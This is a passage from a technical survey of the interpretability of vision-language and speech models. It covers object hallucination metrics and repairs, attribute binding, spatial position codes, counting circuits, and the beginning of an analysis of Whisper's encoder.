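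Late alignment could be especially harmful when an answer requires a fact that isn't in the picture. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, describes this as a two-step problem. To say which country a landmark is in, the model must first identify the landmark and then recall the country. A name in the text is available from the first layer, but the model may identify a landmark in a photograph only after the layers that recall facts about it. Nikankin and colleagues gained only 0.3 to 2.4 points on this task with back-patching, much less than we would expect if this delay were the whole problem. They suggest that the question tokens may also need to process the identity better.

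Whether text has an advantage over images depends on the task. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) deliberately uses tasks on which Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral do better with an image than with text, whereas the late-alignment experiments mostly use tasks whose content is easy to put into words.

### Visual information that never reaches the answer

Some visual tasks have no obvious text equivalent, such as choosing which point on one object corresponds to a marked point on another. A program can do this directly from an image encoder's features by picking the point whose features are most similar to those of the marked point. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared such direct readouts with the answers of VLMs built on the same encoders. Across six visual tasks, the VLMs often performed at chance level, even though the encoders' features contained enough information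 to do much better.

Fu and colleagues tested the image representations at every layer and got about the same accuracy as with the encoder, so the information wasn't simply lost on the way. Tuning the prompt helped only somewhat, while fine-tuning the language model helped most. They concluded from this that the bottleneck was the language model's ability to interpret the visual representations. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), however, found that the information usable for outlining objects grew through the first two thirds of the layers and then fell steeply. It was still present in the middle layers, where the question tokens draw on the image.

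The language model may fail to use this information partly because it has no words for it. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), VLMs match things that have names much better than things that don't, although probes find enough information to match both. Teaching a model invented names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. Fine-tuning the model on the matching task worked better, and its internal states then distinguished the shapes less by name. So the architecture can compare shapes without names, but ordinary training seems to favour relying on names as a shortcut.

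A probe can make a model look more capable than it is, because the probe learns from the data. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang et al., 2025) therefore compared probes for properties such as colour and shape with control probes trained on shuffled labels. The real probes for Qwen2-VL-7B were almost perfect on many properties and did much better than the controls, but those for LLaVA-1.5-7B did only slightly better. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a warning that successful probes can overstate how much a model relies on an image unless researchers also remove the image. Researchers therefore need to check for each model and task whether a VLM contains an answer it doesn't use.

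The language model can also do some of the visual processing itself. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) limited how much CLIP's image tokens could draw on one another. The language model largely made up for the missing context, so the system can sometimes answer well even when its image encoder is weak.

### Do images and text share features?

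If image tokens come to resemble text, the same features may respond to both. Schwettmann and colleagues found early evidence for this in 2023. They connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder trained without text, using a linear projector that was the only part they trained. Some of GPT-J's MLP neurons responded to particular things in pictures and wrote related words into the residual stream. Removing these neurons changed the captions. Because GPT-J's weights stayed frozen, the neurons must have learned to write those words from text alone.

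In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on text activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar but preliminary result for LLaVA. For most of the ImageNet classes examined, some of the strongest features for the image were also among the strongest for the text.

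A model can also recognise a picture without receiving any pixels. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied drawings made of text characters or written as code. They found a feature that responded to eyes in both kinds of drawing and in ordinary prose. The feature depended on context, so it didn't just detect a particular character or line of code. These results, which Anthropic describes as preliminary, suggest that a language model can represent what a drawing depicts, but not that it processes drawings in the same way as photographs.

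A feature that responds to both images and text might still have different effects in each case. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested the effect directly. Suppose a text prompt pairs the names of several animals with the names of their young. After these examples, the model's internal state contains a task vector, which represents what to do with the next animal. Inserting this vector into a run with only a picture of a dog can make the model answer "puppy". Vectors from the original language model also worked in the VLM trained from it. The transfer from text to images fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that the question-processing parts of the image and text circuits are interchangeable.

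A more ambitious claim is that models trained separately on images and on text also become alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that, as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They tested it with pairs of images and captions. For each pair i, they found the k most similar images according to a vision model, V(i), and the k most similar captions according to a language model, T(i), and computed

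alignment = average of |V(i) ∩ T(i)| / k.

Better language models had higher alignment with vision models. But the highest scores were about 0.16, so the two models would agree on fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours. This is well above chance, but Huh and colleagues left open whether it should count as strong alignment. They also acknowledged that images and text contain different information. For example, a model can't determine the exact shade of a wall from a caption that doesn't mention it.

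In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić questioned the measurements, arguing that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even without a real resemblance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared, but the similarity in which items were close neighbours remained. Serra and colleagues found that Chameleon and Emu3 keep image and text tokens in separate regions at every layer, even though both models learned from images and text together. This also complicates the stronger versions of the hypothesis.

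Vision-language-action models extend the same design to robots. OpenVLA divides each dimension of a robot's movement into 256 intervals, assigns a token to each interval, and fine-tunes a language model to output these tokens. In 2025 Häon and colleagues found neurons in such models whose output vectors still corresponded to words about speed or direction. Raising the activations of these neurons changed how robots moved, both in simulation and on a physical arm. Some of the language model's features therefore remain after training on actions and can influence movement. It is less clear how much the robot relies on them without such intervention.

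## Why vision-language models report objects that are not there

Given a photograph of a kitchen, LLaVA-1.5 correctly mentioned the refrigerator and then added an oven that wasn't there. Researchers call this error object hallucination. A fault at almost any point between image and answer could produce it. The encoder may represent the image incorrectly, the language model may add objects that are common in kitchens, attention may go to uninformative tokens, or particular heads and layers may give more weight to text than to the image.

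### Two ways to count the errors

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those that people labelled or mentioned for the same photograph. It covers the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

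CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose there is no bench in an image, but one caption describes a woman on a cell phone sitting on a bench, while another leaves out the bench. One of the five objects mentioned across the two captions is wrong, so CHAIRi is 20%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIRs is 50%.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on how much a model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption". The average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A model could also get a perfect score by naming no objects, so CHAIR needs to be read alongside recall, the share of objects in the photograph that the caption mentions.

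Li and colleagues proposed POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the photograph and half are about absent ones. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy, 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1-score of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%. An F1-score of 67% can therefore mean that a model ignores the image. One of the models they tested answered "yes" to every question in two versions of POPE.

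The hardest version, called adversarial, asks about absent objects that often appear together with the objects in the photograph. InstructBLIP, the best model in the study, was 88.7% accurate when the absent objects were chosen at random and 74.4% accurate on the adversarial version.

### Whether the image tokens already contain the mistake

If the encoder mistakes a shadow for a chair, the image tokens should look as if they contain a chair. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, checked this with the logit lens. They defined the model's internal confidence in object o as

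c(o) = max over layers l and image tokens i of pₗᵢ(o),

where pₗᵢ(o) is the probability that the lens gives to the object's name at token i in layer l.

In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, internal confidence was generally higher for objects in the photograph than for absent ones. It also distinguished real from hallucinated objects in captions much better than the probability the model assigned to the object's name did. The image tokens therefore often contain information that could have prevented the error. Internal confidence doesn't separate real from hallucinated objects perfectly, so some errors may still begin in the encoder.

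### Expectations that override the picture

Li and colleagues found that about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common of the 80 object categories in the COCO dataset. In photographs with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. This suggests that models tend to report objects that are common or that usually appear with others in the image. The findings don't show whether this tendency comes from the language model or the image encoder, because both can learn that tables and chairs go together.

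Researchers use images that conflict with a model's learned associations to separate the effect of the image from the effect of training. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models of up to 72 billion parameters on 493 images of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. In the last layer, the colour shown scored higher than the object's usual colour for 58% of images in InternVL2-8B, the lowest share, and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B, the highest.

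Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then compared the successes with the failures. For each image, they measured how far the model's internal state was from its state for a normally coloured version. The average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that for failures, depending on the model. Linear probes could also read the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. They conclude that the models encode the colour but sometimes answer from prior knowledge instead.

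The probes support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the gap between the two answers' final scores predicts success, but they define success by which answer scores higher, so the result is nearly true by definition. In a causal test, they replaced a middle layer's states for the blue banana with those for a yellow one, which changed between 60% and 84% of answers to "yellow". Replacing only the last token's state changed at most 1%. These results show that the image tokens carry the colour, but they don't explain why the model sometimes ignores it.

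A model can also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. The deeper layers gave this part more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images of altered flags and three-legged animals.

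Attention to a region doesn't prove that the model has read what is there, so Liu, Chen and colleagues also darkened the regions that got little attention and asked the same questions again. Averaged over four tests of reading text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 73.4% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.3% to 75.3% for Gemma 3 27B. The gain was largest for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from 38.5% to 49.6%, but it doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT had found the answer itself, because the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to choose which regions to darken.

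In both studies, the model misreports something visible in the image. The explanation may be different when a model reports an object that is not in the image, such as an oven.

### Is the model looking away from the image?

In simple averages for LLaVA-1.5, hallucinated objects get less image attention than real ones. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that this difference is mostly a side effect of where the words occur, because attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer and hallucinated objects tend to come later. The difference fits a popular explanation of hallucination, that models pay less attention to the image when they hallucinate, but word position accounts for most of it.

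Real objects can seem to get more attention than hallucinated ones just because they come earlier in the caption. Suppose real objects get 30% of a head's attention early in a caption and 10% late, while hallucinated objects get 32% and 12%. If 80% of real objects and 20% of hallucinated ones come early, real objects average 26% and hallucinated ones 16%, even though real objects get less at each position. Zohrabi and colleagues found this kind of reversal at most positions in LLaVA-1.5's captions. When they compared only the first mentions of objects, the difference largely disappeared.

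This doesn't show what the attention picks up. Zohrabi and colleagues point out that some of it may go to tokens that attract a lot of attention but provide little useful visual evidence, though they didn't test this by changing those tokens. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) applies the logit lens to the attention for real and hallucinated objects and uses interventions to divide hallucinations into two types, so a single cause may not explain them all.

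### Parts of the model that favour the wrong answer

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the responsible components in Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6, Llama-3.2-Vision and two sizes of InternVL3. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy on adversarial POPE questions to chance. Then they restored one attention layer or MLP at a time to its output from the undamaged run, and measured the change in

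Δ = score for the right answer − score for the wrong answer.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues assigned components to the grounding pathway if they raised Δ more on correctly answered questions, and to the hallucination pathway if they raised Δ more on hallucinated ones. In all five models, restoring a grounding component on average favored the right answer when the model had originally been correct, and the wrong answer when it had hallucinated. They take this to mean that expectations from language redirect the grounding components.

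Some of this reversal follows from the method, because restoring a component tends to move the answer back towards the undamaged run's answer, which was wrong for hallucinated objects. The question was also the same in both runs, so the original image tokens must have contributed to the false "yes". This would also happen if the encoder had detected something that looked like the missing object.

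Suppressing the hallucination components, by multiplying their outputs by a number below 1, cut hallucinations by between 40% (LLaVA-1.6) and 76% (Llama-3.2-Vision) and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Suppressing random components tended to increase hallucinations slightly. In LLaVA-1.6, suppressing all 30 hallucination components lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, so the researchers suppressed only the ten strongest.

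If a model gives fewer false "yes" answers but its accuracy doesn't rise, it must be giving more false "no" answers, which a small change in accuracy can hide.

The same suppression reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, but it had little effect on errors about attributes in most of them. Colour is an attribute, so this is another reason not to assume that the blue banana results explain why models report objects that are not there.

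### Removing an object from the image tokens

Jiang and colleagues used their internal confidence measure to build a repair that needs no training. For LLaVA-1.5, it works as follows:

1. Compute the internal confidence for each object and treat objects below 0.1 as hallucinations.
2. Give the language model the object's name as text and save the state t of its last token at layer 21.
3. At layer 19, change every image token k whose dot product with t is positive to

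k′ = k − α (k · t / |t|²) t.

4. Let the model write the caption from the edited tokens.

With α = 1, the edit removes exactly the part of k along t. For k = (3, 4) and t = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). Jiang and colleagues used α = 3.5, which gives (−7.5, 4), so the edit pushes the component along t well past zero.

When the correct labels were used to choose which objects to remove, editing out one object at a time removed 86% of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated objects but only 6.9% of its real ones, so the edit doesn't simply ban a word. Editing out all of a caption's hallucinated objects together removed 72.8% of them, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only 23.3%, so the rewritten captions must have contained many new ones.

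Steering is similar but adds a general direction instead of removing a particular object. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added the average difference between the states for miscoloured and normal images, or changed selected features of a sparse autoencoder. At the best layers, accuracy on 293 colour questions rose from 86.0% to 88.1% in LLaVA-1.5, from 83.6% to 87.4% in InternVL2 and from 88.4% to 91.8% in Qwen2-VL. In InternVL2, steering worked best in layer 3 and did almost nothing at the layer where "blue" usually overtakes "yellow". Steering this early could also help by strengthening a colour that the model had encoded too weakly, so the gain isn't specific evidence that prior knowledge overrides the colour.

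### What the repairs cost

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) chose 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 attention heads. They ranked heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words, then removed candidates one at a time to check their effect. They retrained only the 32 chosen heads, and lowered the scores of object words whenever those heads' attention to the image was low.

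The table compares this repair with others. AD-HH adjusts particular heads, and DIML changes attention in the middle layers. All numbers are percentages. The studies used different samples of photographs and settings, so the changes are more comparable than the final scores. The scores for AD-HH and DIML come from their original papers, and the starting values come from Zohrabi and colleagues.

| Repair | Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall or F1 |
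|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting object directions | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.4 → 42.0 | 15.0 → 12.2 | not given |
| Retraining 32 heads, with the word penalty | LLaVA-1.5 | 37.0 → 23.0 | 15.6 → 9.6 | recall 78 → 70 |
| AD-HH | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 → 29.6 | 15.2 → 8.0 | not given |
| DIML | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 → 25.0 | 15.2 → 6.7 | F1 75.1 → 76.1 |
| HaloProbe, deleting objects afterwards | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 → 17.6 | 15.2 → 5.2 | F1 75.1 → 75.2 |
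| HaloProbe, deleting objects afterwards | Qwen3-VL | 24.8 → 12.2 | 8.0 → 4.3 | F1 74.6 → 74.6 |
| HaloProbe, deleting objects afterwards | InternVL3.5 | 31.6 → 16.6 | 8.7 → 5.1 | F1 74.5 → 75.7 |

Sandhu and colleagues' repair also halved the average caption length, from 61 to 30 words, probably because they trained the heads on COCO's short captions. If we treat 1 − CHAIRi as precision, the F1-score falls from about 0.81 to 0.79, so by this measure the captions are no better overall. The choice of heads still mattered. In a separate test on 200 photographs, CHAIRs was 10% after retraining the chosen heads. After retraining random heads, it was 40%, no better than for the unmodified model.

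DIML's F1-score suggests that a repair doesn't have to reduce recall, but repairs may have other side effects. Zohrabi and colleagues found that changing a model's internals can make captions repetitive or unnatural, and Jiang and colleagues saw captions become nonsensical when α was too high. Few of these comparisons test whether the model gets worse at other tasks. *SARGO* (2026), a repair that retrains the model, tests this for Qwen3-VL on the general benchmarks MME and MMStar.

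### Does a successful repair confirm the explanation?

HaloProbe shows that a method can lower hallucination scores without changing whatever caused the errors. It estimates which objects in a finished caption are hallucinated, and GPT-5 then deletes them, which gives the lowest CHAIR scores in the table for LLaVA-1.5. The detector uses the model's attention and confidence, along with each word's position and how often the caption repeats the object. Averaged over three ways of using the detector, CHAIRs was 19.4% with all this information, 22.0% without the detailed attention data, and 36.1% without position and repetition.

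Even an edit inside the model can stop a hallucination without addressing its main cause. Suppose the language model's expectations add 2 to the score for "chair", the image tokens add 0.5, and the model writes the word if the total is above 1. If an edit lowers the image tokens' contribution to −1.5, the total falls to 0.5 and the model no longer writes "chair", although most of the original score came from the expectations. Jiang and colleagues' edit shows that changing the image tokens can prevent a hallucination, but not that the hallucination started in them.

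*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence that clearer image tokens help. It adds a training objective based on what the logit lens shows for image patches. Training with this objective improved accuracy on POPE even when the training data came from a different task, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it. But extra training can change much else in a model, so this result doesn't isolate the cause either.

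### Newer models

Hallucination is less common in newer models. In Zohrabi and colleagues' tests, about a quarter of Qwen3-VL's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with about half of LLaVA-1.5's. Suppressing hallucination components worked in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and darkening unattended regions helped Gemma 3. The evidence for the other internal repairs comes mainly from older models. Subtracting directions was tested mainly on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, retraining heads on LLaVA-1.5, and steering with miscoloured objects on models from the generation of Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

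A repair designed for one model may need to target different components in another. Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that in all five models they studied, hallucination components were concentrated in the early and final layers, while grounding components were mostly in the middle and later layers. But the layer-by-layer patterns had little in common, even between the two sizes of InternVL3.

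## Binding, counting and spatial relations

A vision-language model can also name every property in a picture correctly and attach some of them to the wrong objects. Suppose an image contains a red square and a blue circle, and a model stores only the list "red, blue, square, circle". A blue square and a red circle would give the same list, so the model couldn't tell the two images apart. Adding up feature vectors doesn't help, because

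red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle.

Keeping track of which properties belong together is called the binding problem.

A model could avoid binding errors by having a separate feature for every combination, such as "red square", because it would then have no separate colours and shapes to mix up. But with ten colours and ten shapes, that takes 100 features instead of 20, and nothing learned about red squares would carry over to red circles. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, argue that binding errors are a sign that a model represents properties separately.

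### More errors when objects share properties

Campbell and colleagues gave four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two kinds of search task. In the first, colour alone distinguished the target, a green circle among red circles, and every model was always right, even with 50 other objects in the image. The second required combining colour and shape to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy on this task was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

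They also asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Errors increased with the number of "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up these properties may report a yellow X. This differs from ordinary object hallucination because both "yellow" and "X" are in the picture.

Showing fewer objects at a time helped. In a task with three pairs of objects, GPT-4V listed all the objects' features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs shared one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own image. People make similar mistakes when they must respond before they can look at objects one by one. These experiments can't show where the fault lies, however, because the developers don't give access to the models' internals.

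### Tags that link an object to its description

Language models also have to track which attributes belong to which entity in text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that they attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to an entity and its attributes. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) looked for binding IDs in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. A typical image showed a green sphere and a red cube. The text said that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I, then asked what the sphere contained.

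Their hypothesis was that the activations at object k's image tokens are a sum of content and tag,

Zₖ = f(objectₖ) + b(k),

where b(k) is the same whatever the object is. They tested it as follows:

1. Take two examples in which the same object has the first tag in one and the second tag in the other. Subtracting the activations cancels the content. The average over many such pairs estimates Δ = b(2) − b(1).
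2. In a new example, add Δ to the first object's tokens and subtract it from the second's.
3. Ask what each object contains.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should now match each object with the other object's item. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% for the first object and 5% for the second. The model chose between only two items, so nearly every answer had switched to the other one. Swapping the tags on the items had the same effect.

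Swapping both sets of tags brought accuracy back to 100% and 95%. This is the most convincing result, because two edits that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to restore accuracy when combined. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Saravanan and colleagues estimated Δ from shapes, colours and items that didn't appear in the test, so the tags don't depend on particular objects.

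Swapping the tags on the colour words had no effect, as predicted. The sphere and its item still shared a tag, and the model apparently didn't need the word "green" to connect the two.

It is less clear what the tag on an object represents. The image tokens come before the text, so an object's tag presumably comes from the image. The objects always appeared in the same places, so location is an obvious candidate.

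### Location as an index

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, reached a similar conclusion with Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to complete the caption. The model's state at the last token first separated the images by the position of the object missing from the caption, most clearly around layer 19, and then by its colour and shape a few layers later. Using activation patching, they identified one set of attention heads that computes the position and another, mostly in layers 21 to 27, that uses it to retrieve the object's features.

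Assouel and colleagues then tested the second step directly by changing the keys of the image tokens, which should make the retrieval heads attend to the wrong position. They computed the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the position codes of two objects. When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for one object's colour, the model gave the other's, with an effectiveness of 93% to 99%. The same edit had much less effect in earlier layers.

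*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found the same two stages by patching the last token's state between two images of three coloured squares. In one example, the right answer for the first image is its leftmost square, which is red, and the right answer for the second is its third square, which is black. The third square of the first image is blue. If the state copied from the second image contains a position, the model should answer "blue", and if it contains a colour, "black". Patching had no effect up to layer 19 of Qwen2-VL-7B. In layers 20 to 22 the answer became "blue", and after that "black".

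Weak position codes may explain some binding errors. Assouel and colleagues found that the codes were less distinct when objects shared colours and shapes. In a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was 79% with varied objects and 59% with similar ones. Replacing the last token's state at layer 18 with the average state for the same target position in varied images raised accuracy on similar objects to 70%. This edit gives the model the correct position, so some improvement was expected. More surprisingly, about half the gap remained, which suggests that errors also arise when the model retrieves the features, or in the image tokens.

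### Which patches belong to one object

A position can serve as an index only if the model also groups each object's patches. According to *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), DINO, CLIP and transformers trained on ImageNet labels all represent whether two patches belong to the same object. This signal occupies a small part of the activation space and influences attention, and removing it makes the models perform worse. It is much weaker in MAE, a transformer trained to fill in missing patches, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

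*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) shows that the high overall accuracy of probes for this signal hides a limit. The probability that a probe treats two patches of one object as bound falls with the distance r between them, roughly as

p(r) = c + a e^(−r/ℓ),

where c is a floor above zero and the range ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the object. On a large object, more pairs of patches are far apart compared with ℓ, so binding is weaker.

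A second part of the signal depends on the object's class and doesn't fade with distance. It makes the model more likely to group two separate zebras than a zebra and a tree. This is unhelpful for binding, because similar objects most need to be kept apart. The evidence on distance comes from probes, and nobody has yet tested what causes the first part to fade. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proposes an information-theoretic measure of binding that researchers can apply separately to the class token and the patch tokens.

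Another explanation for the encoder's errors is superposition. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) recorded CLIP's responses to 500 drawings of coloured shapes and found neurons that responded to several properties, including one that responded to squares, circles and the colour pink. For each pair of properties, they compared a neuron-overlap score with how often CLIP's final vectors were closer to the wrong property's average. Pairs with higher overlap scores tended to be confused more often, but the researchers describe the correlation as weak and didn't intervene on the neurons.

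The overlap score is also flawed because it adds up each neuron's share of responses to the two properties. A neuron with 80% of its responses to red and none to squares counts as much as one with 40% to each, though only the second mixes the two. The "neurons" are the outputs of CLIP's MLPs, which are coordinates of the residual stream, where mixed responses are normal. Confusing red with square is also a different error from attaching red to the wrong shape. The study gives reason to investigate whether superposition causes binding errors, but little evidence that it does.

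### Left, right, above and below

The position codes could come from the vision encoder or from the language model. Cui and colleagues trained probes on object tokens in the projected image to predict whether an object was first, second or third. When they applied the probes to background tokens, the predictions formed strips. For objects arranged from left to right, background tokens above and below an object had the same position code as the object.

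The strips affect the answer. Cui and colleagues swapped the tokens of the left and right squares, keeping the colours the same so that only the position information changed. Swapping only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping the strips as well made the model name the square on the wrong side. By contrast, Neo and colleagues found that information about a small object's identity lies mostly in the tokens on and around it.

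The language model can also work out the order itself. When Cui and colleagues removed the position information from the image tokens, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. Without it, the squares' tokens acquired new position codes in the middle layers, and swapping those codes changed the answer.

The researchers tested whether stronger codes would reduce errors by adding the probes' directions to every image token and asking the model about objects in ordinary photographs.

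| Model | Unchanged | Random directions added | Position directions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 57% | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 65% | 82% |

These scores are somewhat inflated because the strength of the edit varied from question to question, but improvements remained when Cui and colleagues chose the strength on separate examples. It is less clear why the edit works. It doesn't depend on where the objects are, so it can't provide information about which one is on the left. Directions learned from horizontal arrangements also corrected 33% of errors about vertical ones, nearly as many as vertical directions did (35%). Cui and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared code for order, but it would also fit a more general effect, such as making the language model rely more on spatial information of any kind.

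### A running count

To count objects, a model must separate them and count each one once. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found the logit lens too noisy for numbers and built a tool, CountScope. It copies one object's activations into a short prompt that contains a single placeholder and the question of how many objects there are. The model's answer indicates what number the activations contain.

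In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, successive objects tended to give successive numbers, as if the model kept a running count in the order of the image tokens. In images with five objects, the last object gave "five" with a probability of 0.76, but the fourth gave "four" with a probability of only 0.34. The pattern was much clearer for lists of words. The total was usually easiest to read near the last object, often at the lower right, but background tokens also contained it.

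If this is a real counter, it should continue from whatever number it receives. Hasani and colleagues took the last k objects of one image and patched them over the first k objects of another. The predicted answer is

N(source) + N(target) − k.

With four objects in the source, five in the target and k = 2, the model should answer 7, because the count continues from four at the target's third object. Patching raised the probability of the predicted answer and lowered that of the original answer, and the average size of these two changes was between 0.22 and 0.51. So the counter exists, but it doesn't fully determine the answer.

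The signal weakened beyond five objects, close to the point where accuracy dropped in Campbell and colleagues' tests. *Counting Circuits* (2026) likewise reports precise answers for small numbers and noisy estimates for larger ones. Hasani and colleagues suggest that the model's depth limits its counting, because small counts became readable in early layers and large ones only in later layers. With 10 to 20 objects, the model was right 10.0% of the time. Drawing lines that divided the image into four parts raised this to 50.4%, while asking the model to reason step by step without the lines gave 15.3%. Hasani and colleagues argue that the lines let the model count each part separately, but the lines may also make the objects easier to tell apart.

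### Failures of the encoder and of the language model

Much of the evidence suggests that counting errors arise in the language model. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* uses pictures of Go boards and finds that, for numbers beyond those in training, the full models fail but linear probes can still read the quantity from the vision encoder.

The last text token can encode the correct count even when the model answers incorrectly. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on that token in four models. On drawings of one to nine objects, most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1-score above 80%, even though the weakest model, InternVL2-1B, answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Steering this model along the probe's directions raised accuracy on one set of drawings from about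 27% to 46%. However, the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction, so the experiment shows that the direction can change the answer but doesn't show that the model had already worked out the count.

Training can improve how the language model uses the image. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four games with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play. The model's success rate in FrozenLake, where a player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, rose from 16% to 78%. It also improved on questions about still images from the games, by up to about 11 percentage points. Supervised training on expert play brought no such gain.

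During training on FrozenLake, the accuracy of a probe for the number of holes stayed between 66% and 69% on the encoder's output but rose from 81% to 93% in a middle layer of the language model. Attention per image token increased by only about 5%, from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average for all tokens. Adding a constant to the image's attention scores in the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement on questions, so attention seems to contribute to that improvement.

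The title's contrast between attending and perceiving is too sharp. Even before training, the probe was more accurate in the language model than on the encoder's output, so the language model was already making visual information easier to read. Improving this step could reasonably count as better perception. The study shows only that the encoder's output didn't become more informative for these probes.

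Spatial errors can't be assigned as neatly, because the encoder supplies most of the position information and the language model has to use it.

Newer open models do well on simple scenes. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered every question about the order of three coloured squares and 88% of those about composites of real photographs, compared with 73% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.9% on CountBench, a set of real photographs that El-Shangiti and colleagues limited to nine objects. Asking again whenever a probe predicted an error raised this to 88.6%, but asking again every time worked just as well (89.0%). These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence of how the largest models of late 2026 perform.

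## Speech and audio models

Speech recognisers first turn sound into something like a picture. OpenAI's Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio, takes in 30 seconds at a time as a spectrogram, a grid that gives the strength of each frequency band at each moment. In Whisper tiny, the smallest version, the grid has 80 bands and 3,000 time steps, according to *analysis of whisper tiny using sparse autoencoders*, so each step covers a hundredth of a second.

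A transformer encoder converts the spectrogram into 1,500 vectors, or frames, one for every 20 milliseconds. A transformer decoder then writes the transcript token by token. It draws on the words already written through self-attention, and on the sound through cross-attention, in which each head adds

Σᵢ αₜᵢ V eᵢ

to the token at position t. Here eᵢ is frame i of the encoder's output, αₜᵢ is the attention that frame receives, and V is the head's fixed matrix. The frames are the decoder's only source of information about the sound.

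### Speech sounds in the encoder

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid (2023) ran 10,000 two-second clips through Whisper tiny and listened to the ones that most activated each neuron. Of the first 50 neurons in one encoder MLP, 37 were labeled with a speech sound, such as "m" or "ch". Two responded to noise, one responded to a microphone turning on, and ten got no label.

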